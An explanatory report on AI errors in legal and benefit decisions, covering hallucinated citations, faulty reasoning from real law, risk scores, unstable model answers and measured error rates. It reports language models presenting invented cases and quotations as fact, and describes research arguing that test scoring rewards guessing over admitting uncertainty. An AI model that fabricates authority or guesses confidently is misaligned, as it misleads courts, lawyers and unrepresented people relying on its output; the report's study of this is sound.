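# AI errors in courts and public administration: hallucinations, faulty reasoning and the risk of unjust decisions

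## What counts as an AI error in a legal decision?

An AI error in a legal decision is a mistake that enters the decision through a computer system. The system may cite a court case that never existed, overestimate the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing, or stop a benefit because a programmer misread the statute. Courts and the public agencies that pay unemployment and disability benefits all make legal decisions, and they have begun to give parts of the work to AI. The people who appear before them also use AI, some because they cannot afford a lawyer. An estimated 75 percent of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026).

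### Three kinds of system

Rule-based automation is software that applies fixed rules to records and issues or proposes a decision. For example, a benefits agency might program a rule that stops payment once a claimant's reported earnings pass a limit. The same input always gives the same output, and the program does not learn from data. Many engineers would not call this AI. It is included here because it leaves officials and claimants with the same problem as newer systems do, which is finding out whether a machine's answer is right.

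A risk assessment instrument is a formula that scores how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Developers build it from records of past defendants, and a judge may see the score when deciding on bail or a sentence. In *JudgeGPT*, a comparison of court technology in Brazil, China and the United States, Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) write that predictive systems find patterns in historical data and cope badly with situations outside those patterns. This weakness also applies to risk assessment instruments.

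A language model is a system trained to predict text. It can write briefs, summaries and draft decisions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A language model composes new text rather than retrieving existing documents as a search engine does. It does so partly by chance, so the same question can yield different answers, as Ferrari and colleagues point out. Its characteristic failure is the hallucination, which is output presented as fact that is false or has no source.

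### An eviction, from notice to appeal

An eviction in New Mexico begins outside court, when the landlord serves the tenant a notice of three to seven days, according to the New Mexico Courts chart *The Eviction Process* (2026). The landlord then files a lawsuit, the court serves the tenant a summons, the tenant files an answer, and both sides attend a hearing and receive a decision. If the tenant loses and stays, a sheriff removes them.

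A landlord can use AI as early as the first notice in an eviction case. In *Using AI Rental Forms Can Lead To Longer Evictions*, Rau reports that Peter Shapiro, a housing mediator in Boston, now regularly meets landlords whose ChatGPT notices lack legally required information. Rau writes for MassLandlords, an association that offers its members its own forms, so she has a reason to stress the danger. But missing information is a familiar defect in such notices, and a judge who spots it may make the landlord start again.

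The next risk is that the tenant misses the short deadline to answer. Utah Courts give tenants three business days from receipt of the papers. A tenant who does not respond may face a default judgment, which Alaska Court System's *Steps in a Eviction Case* describes as an order for what the landlord asks, made without hearing the tenant's side. Stanford University reports that in Los Angeles County in 2023, more than half of tenants in eviction cases filed no answer and about a third of cases ended in default judgment. Nearly 92 percent of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14 percent of tenants.

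When a tenant defaults in a landlord's lawsuit, nobody on the tenant's side checks the landlord's papers, so only court staff can catch mistakes in them. Stanford researchers and the Los Angeles court are piloting the Default Assistant, which uses AI to help staff identify legal errors before the court enters judgment. But staff who come to depend on the tool may stop looking for errors it misses. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

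If the tenant does answer, the parties submit evidence and legal argument, and lawyers may use AI for both. Yale law students found AI-generated inaccuracies in a brief that the law firm GLG Law filed in an eviction case before the Connecticut Supreme Court. Rau reports that the firm's lawyers said they had used AI to organise, format and review the brief and had not noticed that it altered the text. According to a brief on the other side, quoted by Government Technology, false citations do most harm to people without lawyers, who may assume that an opposing lawyer's brief describes the case law accurately.

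Tenants use the same tools. Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, used ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, to research case law and draft her responses on appeal. The Independent reports that she overturned her eviction notice and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent. One reported success is little evidence of how other tenants fare, but an unrepresented person may have no better help available.

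Then somebody drafts the ruling and a judge signs it. The drafter may be the judge, a clerk or a research attorney (a staff lawyer who prepares cases for the judge). In many US courts, it may also be one party's lawyer, who writes a proposed order for the judge to sign. If that lawyer uses AI, an error in the draft can become an error in the court's order.

Courts are also testing AI for their own drafting. Six Los Angeles judges and their research attorneys have tested a tool from Learned Hand for research, summaries of motions and help with tentative rulings, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. A court spokesperson said that the tests use motions that judges have already decided, although the contract also permits tests on live cases. Lawrence Riff, the supervising civil judge, told the Daily Journal that judges are not using generative AI to draft orders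 (*LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?*, 2026). Both accounts can be true if the tool drafts rulings only for motions that have already been decided.

The National Center for State Courts, which supports US state courts, has ranked uses of AI in courts by risk. In the version reproduced by the R Street Institute, a think tank, legal research and opinion drafting carry moderate risk, while pretrial risk assessment carries high risk. This ranking is open to question because a drafted opinion becomes the court's decision once a judge signs it.

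In an appeal, the losing party asks a higher court to correct the decision. LawInfo's *Eviction Court Hearings* warns tenants that an appeal is not a second chance to present the same case. Appeals can generally correct only errors of procedure or law, and they may cost money the tenant does not have. According to the City of San Antonio's *Eviction Process*, a tenant who appeals must file a cash deposit, a bond or a statement of inability to pay, and must pay rent into the court registry within five days.

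### A benefit claim

A claim for benefits starts inside an agency and goes through most of its stages there. For US disability benefits, a field office of the Social Security Administration checks the non-medical conditions, and state examiners gather the medical evidence and make the first decision, according to the National Academies' *Disability Adjudication Policy* (2026). A claimant who disagrees can ask for reconsideration, and then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who decides cases within the agency. The judge had no part in the earlier decisions, according to the Social Security Administration's *Disagree with Your Disability Decision?* (2021). The claimant can then appeal to the agency's Appeals Council, and after that to a federal court.

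AI can affect a benefit claim before the agency opens a file. Doctors now use it to write medical records, and the National Academies (2026) held a workshop on how this affects the records and the benefit decisions based on them. Within the agency, adjudicators at the hearing and appeal levels use software called Insight, which analyses the text of disability decisions and alerts them to possible quality problems, according to an inventory by the Social Security Administration (2024).

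Nevada has gone further with unemployment benefits. A state official called a referee holds a hearing on each appeal and used to write every ruling. Under the plan described in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a Google-run tool reviews the hearing material and documents, checks the relevant law and writes a ruling, which the referee must approve. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not use information from all the documents. The agency's director says his staff have fixed both faults.

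A claimant who loses before the referee can seek judicial review, in which a court checks whether the agency followed the law and had evidence for its decision but does not decide the claim afresh. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (Fordham IPLJ, 2024) notes that in Nevada the district court may not substitute its own judgment for the referee's. The referee's reading of the AI draft may therefore be the last time anyone with power over the outcome weighs the facts.

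### The types of error

According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), hallucinations have no agreed classification yet, though courts tend to recognise the plainer kinds, such as a fake case or a fake quotation from a real one. The six types below cover all three kinds of system. The examples are invented, and all but the prediction example concern one tenant, who receives court papers on a Friday and has three business days to answer, so her deadline is Wednesday.

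| Type of error | Example | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | The landlord's brief cites a ruling on late rent that no court ever issued. | Language model |
| Misgrounded citation | The brief cites a real ruling on shop leases for a rule about homes that appears nowhere in it. | Language model |
| Invented fact | A summary of the file includes an admission of debt that the tenant never made. | Language model |
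| Wrong inference from correct premises | A draft order has the right Friday and the right three-day rule, but puts the deadline on Monday. | Language model |
| Wrong prediction | A formula rates a defendant as likely to miss her court date, although she would have come. | Risk assessment instrument |
| Wrongly programmed rule | The court's software counts calendar days instead of business days, in this case and in every other. | Rule-based automation |

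Real filings often mix these types of error. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a public database of such incidents called *AI Hallucination Cases*. For *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT, it lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law.

The boundaries between types of error are not always sharp. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a test of commercial legal research tools, counts an answer as a hallucination if it contains incorrect information or falsely asserts that a source supports a proposition. A correct rule cited to the wrong case is therefore still a hallucination. One tool produced a provision of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, which is plainly fabricated authority. Another relied on an abortion-law standard that was real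 but that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Charlotin's database, as Pfefferkorn describes it, has a separate category for outdated law, but such a citation can also count as misgrounded, because the source no longer supports the statement as a claim about current law.

The types differ in how a reader can detect them. A reader can find out that a case is fabricated within minutes by searching a legal database, but has to read the ruling to spot a misgrounded citation and redo the reasoning to spot a wrong inference. A wrongly programmed rule can look normal in any single file, even though the mistake affects every case the software handles.

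Errors in individual predictions are hard to identify. If a formula gives a defendant a 30 percent chance of missing court and she appears, that does not make the score wrong. If the judge detains her because of the score, nobody will learn whether she would have appeared. Researchers can measure the accuracy of a risk assessment instrument only across many people, and even then mainly among those whom judges released.

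### Wrong text, wrong result, unfair procedure

An error in the text is a false statement or a faulty step of reasoning in a document. An error changed the result if the decision would have gone the other way without it. A procedure is unfair when a party does not get a proper chance to be heard, whatever the result.

An error in the text, a wrong result and unfair treatment do not always occur together, as the case of the tenant with the Friday papers shows. Suppose the landlord's brief cites an invented ruling, but she does owe the rent and a real statute gives the landlord the same right. The result is correct even though the text is wrong. Now suppose a clerk trusts the miscounted Monday deadline, the court enters a default judgment on Tuesday, and she arrives on Wednesday with proof that she paid. The error has changed the result. If she arrives with no defence, the judgment was right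 on the merits, but the court still treated her unfairly because it ruled before her time to respond had run out.

It is less clear whether it is also unfair to say nothing about the use of AI. According to LAist, the Los Angeles and Riverside courts would not tell reporters whether plaintiffs know that the Learned Hand tool is being tried on their cases. Courts do not normally tell the parties which clerk drafted what, so a judge could regard the tool as one more assistant. But a party who does not know about the tool has no reason to look for the mistakes it typically makes.

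Courts can deal with an error in the text without deciding whether it affected anyone's rights. MLex's *Conn. Justices Order Education For Atty Who Missed AI Flubs* reports that the justices in the Connecticut eviction case attributed seven ChatGPT errors to negligence and ordered a GLG Law attorney to take further legal education. That finding did not settle who was right about the eviction. When two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained made-up quotations and other errors, the withdrawals alone did not show that the wrong side had won.

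Showing that an error changed the result is much harder, and the burden of proof often falls on the person who complains of it. This burden is the duty to prove a disputed point, and the party who bears it loses if the evidence falls short. Someone who appeals usually has to show both that the error occurred and that it affected the result. Otherwise the court may treat it as harmless error, a mistake that made no difference to the result, and let the decision stand.

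To tell whether a false citation changed a ruling, we have to ask what the judge would have decided without it. A ruling often rests on several grounds, and any of the sound ones may have been enough. The judge's written reasons may not show how much weight the false citation carried. There may also be no agreed right answer to compare the ruling with. Magesh and colleagues stress that legal questions often have no single clear-cut answer.

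AI adds further obstacles. Running a language model again may not reproduce the text that misled the judge. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts require disclosure only when AI wrote an entire document, so they need not disclose that a person edited a ruling from an AI draft. An agency's accuracy figures may also leave out errors. Nevada's contract requires a 90 percent success rate, which means that state workers must judge the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. This rate measures agreement, so a mistake that the workers share with the tool counts as a success.

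## Why do language models cite law that does not exist?

Language models cite law that does not exist because their developers train them to write likely text, and a false citation can look as likely as a true one. The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case about a personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin, the claimant's lawyers turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that no court had issued. When the court and the other side questioned these cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more false citations. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the cases instead of withdrawing them.

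Six weeks before the *Mata* ruling, an Australian appeal court had already found fictitious authorities in the papers of a man without a lawyer and suspected that he had used a program such as ChatGPT.

### How a model composes a citation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next token is, given the text so far, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. This process does not check whether the finished sentence is true.

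The model gets its probabilities from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it processes a huge body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict that text better. It becomes good at predicting patterns that recur, and the format of US case citations recurs constantly. In "995 F.2d 348 (2d Cir. 1993)", 995 is the volume, F.2d is the law report series, 348 is the page, and the brackets contain the court and year. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that this fixed format makes fake citations easy to generate, because an AI system only has to follow the template (The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)).

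Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give an example that uses this very volume and page. The false citation names the case as *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. Every part of it is plausible, but the case printed on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

The fake opinions in *Mata* came about in the same way. If a user asks for the full text of a case, the most likely reply is text that reads like a court opinion, whether or not the case exists. Asking the model to correct its own mistakes is no safeguard. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to fix them. He filed the new version without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were misrepresented or did not appear in the cited rulings.

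### Facts that appear rarely in the training text

A model can learn the format of a citation without learning which case is on page 348. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why a model will often lack such particular facts, even if its training text contains no mistakes.

Their proof compares writing true statements with an easier task, which is sorting statements into true and false. They use the model's own probabilities to do the sorting: a statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that

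error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

The error rate is the chance that the model writes something false. The sorting error is the share of statements it wrongly labels as true or false, when half are true and half are random falsehoods. V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is tiny for a question such as a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. When both V/E and δ are small, a model that sorts 10 percent of such statements wrongly will write falsehoods at least about 20 percent of the time.

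Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest when the facts follow no pattern. Nothing about a person predicts their birthday, so a model can learn the date only from text that states it. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning draws on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a narrower version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

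A model cannot work out a ruling's volume and page numbers from the facts of a rent dispute. It has to learn them from its training text, where thousands of documents may cite a landmark decision, while an ordinary eviction ruling may appear once or never. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that an annotator checked every mention of a statute or precedent in models' answers to the written part of the exam. The annotator marked 66.9 percent of the mentions of precedents as hallucinations, against 14.8 percent for statutes. The gap is consistent with this explanation, since statutes probably recur more often in training text, although the study did not count how often each type of source appears.

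But rarity cannot be the whole explanation. Among the ChatGPT models Liu and colleagues tested, versions of GPT-4o cited the least-known cases but had the lowest rate of false citations.

### Why the model does not say "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else. During post-training, the further training that follows pretraining, developers could teach a language model to hold back when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to judge their models work against this.

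Of ten widely used tests that researchers examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit at best. On those nine, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being correct earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Tuning a model to do well on such tests therefore trains it to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

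They propose telling the model how sure it must be and deducting points for mistakes. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points. With t at 90 percent, a mistake loses nine points. A model that is 60 percent sure of a citation would then score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average by answering, so it would do better to abstain.

This argument is based on incentives, not on an experiment with legal citations. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and a company also chooses how to train its own models, whatever the public tests reward. But the argument does fit the way people use these systems in law. Someone who asks for a draft brief expects it to cite authorities, and a draft with gaps where the citations belong looks like a failure.

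### What a search adds, and how it goes wrong

Retrieval-augmented generation is a method in which software searches a document collection for the passages that best match a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model writes its answer from these passages, so it can copy a citation instead of reconstructing it. In the Japanese study, every model hallucinated less when the researchers supplied the text of the law.

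Some vendors promised much more than a reduction in hallucinations. *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, an early version of the study by Magesh and colleagues, quotes LexisNexis advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". This promise is about links, and a working link proves only that a document exists. The document may still not support the sentence that cites it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that researchers should test whether the source supports the claim in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and at the right stage of a case.

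The search may return the wrong document. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* quotes an example in which the source defined "moral turpitude", which resembled the legal term in question but had an unrelated meaning. Search software matches words or general meaning, and two terms can be similar in both even though the law treats them as separate.

The reliability of a legal research tool depends on its search method as well as its language model, so a buyer cannot judge the tool by the model alone. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) combined four language models with two search methods, one that matches keywords and one that compares meaning. On questions about a national civil code, 8.3 percent of GPT-5's answers contained an unsupported claim with keyword search and 22.0 percent with meaning-based search. Mixtral, an open model,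 showed the opposite pattern, with 41.1 percent for keyword search and 13.7 percent for meaning-based search.

The model can misread even the right document. A judgment sets out the losing side's argument before rejecting it, and a summary may present that argument as the court's ruling. The model may also drop an exception or add a detail from its training that the document does not contain.

Overruled law is a separate problem. A good legal collection keeps old decisions, and an overruled case may match the wording of a question better than the case that replaced it. Unless the software checks whether a decision is still valid, the model may present it as current. In January 2026 a lawyer in Georgia and an unrepresented party in Kansas each relied on overturned case law, according to Charlotin. His entries do not name the tools, so these errors may have come from a model without search.

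Finally, the user's question may contain a mistake. A Utah tenant who has three business days to answer an eviction lawsuit might ask which ruling gives her thirty. The system should correct her about the deadline, but it may instead search for rulings about thirty days and build an answer on whatever it finds. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) regards this as probably the most likely outcome, and the most worrying, when people without lawyers bring their misconceptions to a language model.

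Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on manually written false-premise questions, but their main set contained only 13 of these among its 317 questions, too few for a precise rate. They also found that questions worded as a legal expert would ask them generally led to fewer hallucinations than questions worded for a citizen or a civil officer. If real users show the same pattern, the people least able to spot errors will encounter more of them.

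### Measured rates

The best-known figures are out of date. Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked general chatbots about US federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. Magesh and colleagues then tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases, and found rates between 17 and 33 percent. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes these as rates of fabricated citations, but Magesh and colleagues used a broader definition of hallucination. LLRX notes that the tools they tested predate Protégé and CoCounsel, which the two companies released in 2025.

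Liu and colleagues provide the clearest comparison over time. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 case citations against two legal databases. About 25 percent of citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, an increase too large to attribute to chance. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference, so these rates exclude real cases cited for the wrong point. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and newer models may perform differently.

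Das and colleagues built eight systems with a search step and asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and the civil code. Depending on the system, 8 to 48 percent of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The worst results came from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The best figure needs some caution because a stricter measure, which is supposed to count only claims that the evidence contradicts, gives the same system 16.6 percent instead of 8.3. If both measures classified claims in the same way, the stricter count could not be higher.

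Commercial tools have done better in a test by the benchmarking company Vals AI, although it measured something different. In 2025, its *VLAIR* study tested three legal products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. An answer counted as accurate if it was correct in substance and contained no errors. Alexi, one of the vendors, says that its tool reached 80 percent against 71 percent for the lawyers (Alexi), so even by the vendor's own account one answer in five fell short. LawNext (2025) reports that some products did not always answer and instead said that they could not find the right documents, which is what a careful researcher would want. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent, so the results cannot replace those of Magesh and colleagues for the tools that most law firms buy.

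Software can catch some false citations before a court sees them. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 check the excerpts with access to legal databases. It found 84.4 percent of the errors. But its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55 percent, which implies that more than half of its warnings were about correct citations. It did worst on wrong page references, finding about half of them. A lawyer who uses such a checker still has to look up the citations it flags and cannot assume that the others are correct.

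Even a low rate of false citations matters in a long document. Suppose that 2 percent of the citations a tool writes are false, and that each error is independent of the others. The chance that all 30 citations in a brief are real is then 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55 percent, so the brief has about a 45 percent chance of containing at least one false citation. At the 1.23 percent rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, that chance would be about 31 percent, and at GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57 percent it would be about 87 percent.

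False citations tend to cluster in the same briefs. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. At a given error rate, clustering means that fewer briefs contain false citations, but each of those contains more. For example, if 2 percent of citations are false, 100 briefs with 30 citations each will contain 60 false citations. If the errors are independent, about 45 of the briefs will contain at least one. If every faulty brief contains 15, only four briefs will be faulty.

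### What Charlotin's database counts

Most statements about the scale of the problem in real cases rely on Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, which listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the page listed 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. Ott (2026), in *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work*, also puts the total above 2,000.

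Charlotin normally adds an entry only when a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, but he also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation. By Vaquill's count, people without lawyers account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

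These numbers do not give an error rate, because no one knows how many filings were written with AI, including those that nobody challenged. The rise could reflect more use of AI, more careful checking by judges and opposing lawyers, or both. The database also cannot be used to rank the tools. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. ChatGPT appears most often, but that may only mean that more people use it.

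Some errors never appear in a court's findings. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the judge warned an unrepresented plaintiff without establishing whether his brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's checking software found at least two (Charlotin). Totals also differ between collections. In early June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 US cases, while the legal database Lexis had attached warnings to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797, according to UNC Law Library. In Britain, a tracker run by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*), whereas Charlotin had listed 59 in June.

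The database also over-represents errors that are easy to find. The company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors and classed 53 percent as fabricated citations, 26 percent as misrepresentations of real cases and 20 percent as false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Misrepresentations take more work to detect than invented cases, so they probably make up more than 26 percent of the errors in filings.

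The number of cases also does not measure how many were wrongly decided. The Louisiana judge who found seven bad quotations still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite their hallucinations because they are right on the merits. In *Flycatcher*, the client lost because the judge entered a default judgment as a penalty after the lawyer kept filing false citations, not because the invented cases had persuaded her of anything.

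## Can a model reason wrongly from real law and true facts?

A language model can quote a real statute, describe the evidence accurately and still reach the wrong result. The mistake is then in its reasoning from the law and facts to that result. Checking the sources will not reveal it, because they all exist and the model describes them accurately.

### A worked example

Consider an invented statute on rental deposits:

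1. A landlord who keeps any part of a deposit for more than 30 days after the tenant moves out must pay the tenant twice the amount kept.
2. Subsection 1 does not apply if the landlord posted the tenant an itemised list of damage within those 30 days.
3. The landlord must prove that he posted the list in time.

A tenant moved out on 1 June. The landlord kept $700 of her $1,200 deposit and returned the rest. In July she received a letter from him listing damage. The letter is dated 28 June, but the envelope is postmarked 5 July. There is no other evidence of when he posted it.

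Correct reasoning starts with the deadline, which was 1 July, 30 days after 1 June. The landlord kept $700 past that date, so subsection 1 applies unless the exception does. The exception depends on when he posted the list, and the only evidence of that is a postmark four days after the deadline. He has not proved that he posted it in time, so he owes twice $700, or $1,400.

A language model might instead reason like this. The landlord kept $700 beyond the 30-day limit. However, subsection 2 protects a landlord who posts an itemised list within 30 days. The list is dated 28 June, three days before the limit. The exception therefore applies, and the landlord owes nothing.

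Every statement in the wrong version is true except the conclusion. The mistake is the unstated assumption that the landlord posted the letter on the day he dated it. A clerk who compares the draft with the statute and the letter will find that it describes both correctly. To catch the mistake, she has to notice that the date of posting matters under the statute, and then check the envelope.

### Other mistakes in the same case

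A model can also go wrong by overlooking an exception. If the postmark in the deposit case were 28 June, the exception in subsection 2 would apply and the landlord would owe nothing. A draft that applied only subsection 1 would wrongly award the tenant $1,400. Exceptions in real laws can be harder to find, because they may be in a different chapter from the rule.

If the tenant threw the envelope away and nobody can show when the landlord posted the letter, he loses, because subsection 3 puts the burden of proof on him. A draft that rejects her claim because she has not shown that the list was late reverses that burden. The mistake is easy to miss because claimants do have to prove most of their case.

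A model can also get dates and amounts wrong. If it counts 1 June as the first day, it puts the deadline on 30 June, which would change the result for a letter posted on 1 July. If it doubles the whole deposit, it calculates an award of $2,400 instead of $1,400.

A summary can lead to the wrong result even if every statement in it is true. If it includes the date of the letter but leaves out the postmark, a judge who reads only the summary has no reason to ask about the envelope and will probably find for the landlord.

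A model can also stretch a holding, the part of a ruling that settles the legal question in that case. Suppose an earlier court excused a landlord who posted his list four days late because a flood had closed every post office in town. A draft might cite the case for a general rule that a few days' delay does not matter. The case is real and the landlord won, but he won because of the flood. A reader could miss this misgrounded citation even after opening the ruling.

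Finally, the reasons in a draft may not be what produced the answer. Eric Posner, a law professor, made this point about AI systems in a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* A model composes its explanation by predicting likely text, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence of how it reached the result. One way to check is to change the fact that supposedly decided the case. If the model's stated reason for finding for the tenant is the 5 July postmark, but it still finds for her when the postmark is changed to 28 June, the postmark was not the real reason.

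### The same case for judges and models

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's answers, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded in the same way, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges.

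In a follow-up called *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used a problem that 61 federal judges had answered. Two people from the same state have a car accident in another state, and the court must choose which state's law applies. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota courts follow a more flexible standard, which the designers of the experiment took to require the law of the state where both people live. The designers also varied the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic, which made eight versions. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech magazine article, gives these results:

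| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges' 52 percent may reflect legitimate discretion as well as error, because a flexible standard gives judges some room to avoid a bad result. A French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, reports that every judge followed the law in two of the eight versions, both under Wyoming's fixed rule. But judges made mistakes in other versions under that rule, and discretion does not explain those mistakes.

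The newest models in the table did much better than older ones. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that language models summarise legal texts well but struggle with structured legal reasoning. The best models no longer seem to struggle with it in short problems. But in the accident problem, GPT-5 had all the information it needed and had to choose between two states. A perfect score does not show that a model would find one postmark in a long file, or an exception that neither party mentioned.

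Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, for example by telling it to consider sympathy, and failed. Their summary of the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude wrote and they lightly edited, attributes GPT-4o's strictness to something "deeply embedded in its architecture". This conclusion goes too far, because Posner and Saran tested different prompts on one model and so could not separate the effect of its architecture from that of its training.

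A larger study, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), did find that prompts have some effect. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models became somewhat less strict when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would decide, but they were still far more rigid than people. They largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice.

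This rigidity can be a legal mistake. Many statutes require the decision-maker to weigh the circumstances, for instance by allowing a late appeal if the person had good cause. If a claimant missed the deadline because she was in hospital, a decision based only on the date misapplies the statute.

### Asking the same question again

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether models give the same answer each time they are asked the same question. The researchers used 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, so the questions were hard. OpenAI's o1 model shortened each case to the facts and the best arguments for each side, and changed the names. The researchers then asked three models each question 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to zero.

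Even so, Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers about who should win on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. This measure is strict, since one different answer in 20 was enough to count as inconsistent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not establish the cause, but suggest that companies' servers may round numbers slightly differently or do the calculations in a different order.

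Suppose a model favours the tenant in 14 of 20 runs and the landlord in six. If the tenant and the landlord each ask once, there is a 42 percent chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) that they get opposite answers.

A legal expert compared pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers conflicted because they gave the arguments different weight. Someone who reads only one answer therefore cannot tell that the next run might favour the other side.

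Newer models may be more stable than these, which date from 2024. But a more recent Czech test still found large variation in small, cheap models. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, asked four models how divorcing parents should divide the care of their children, and ran each version of the case 20 times. In one version, one parent had repeatedly hurt the other. GPT-5 nano gave that parent an average of 22 percent of the children's time when it was Eve and 2 percent when it was Adam. The standard deviation for Eve was 34 percentage points, so identical requests produced very different answers.

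When the researchers replaced the names with neutral labels, the order reversed. The parent in Adam's position got 15 percent and the one in Eve's got 5 percent. This looks like an effect of gender, but chance could explain part of it because the answers varied so much. Harašta and colleagues call their results exploratory.

The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. According to Harvard Law School, the graduate student Carissa Chen put 100 questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one praising the colour red, could affect a model's answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable. The same product could also give a different answer a few months later.

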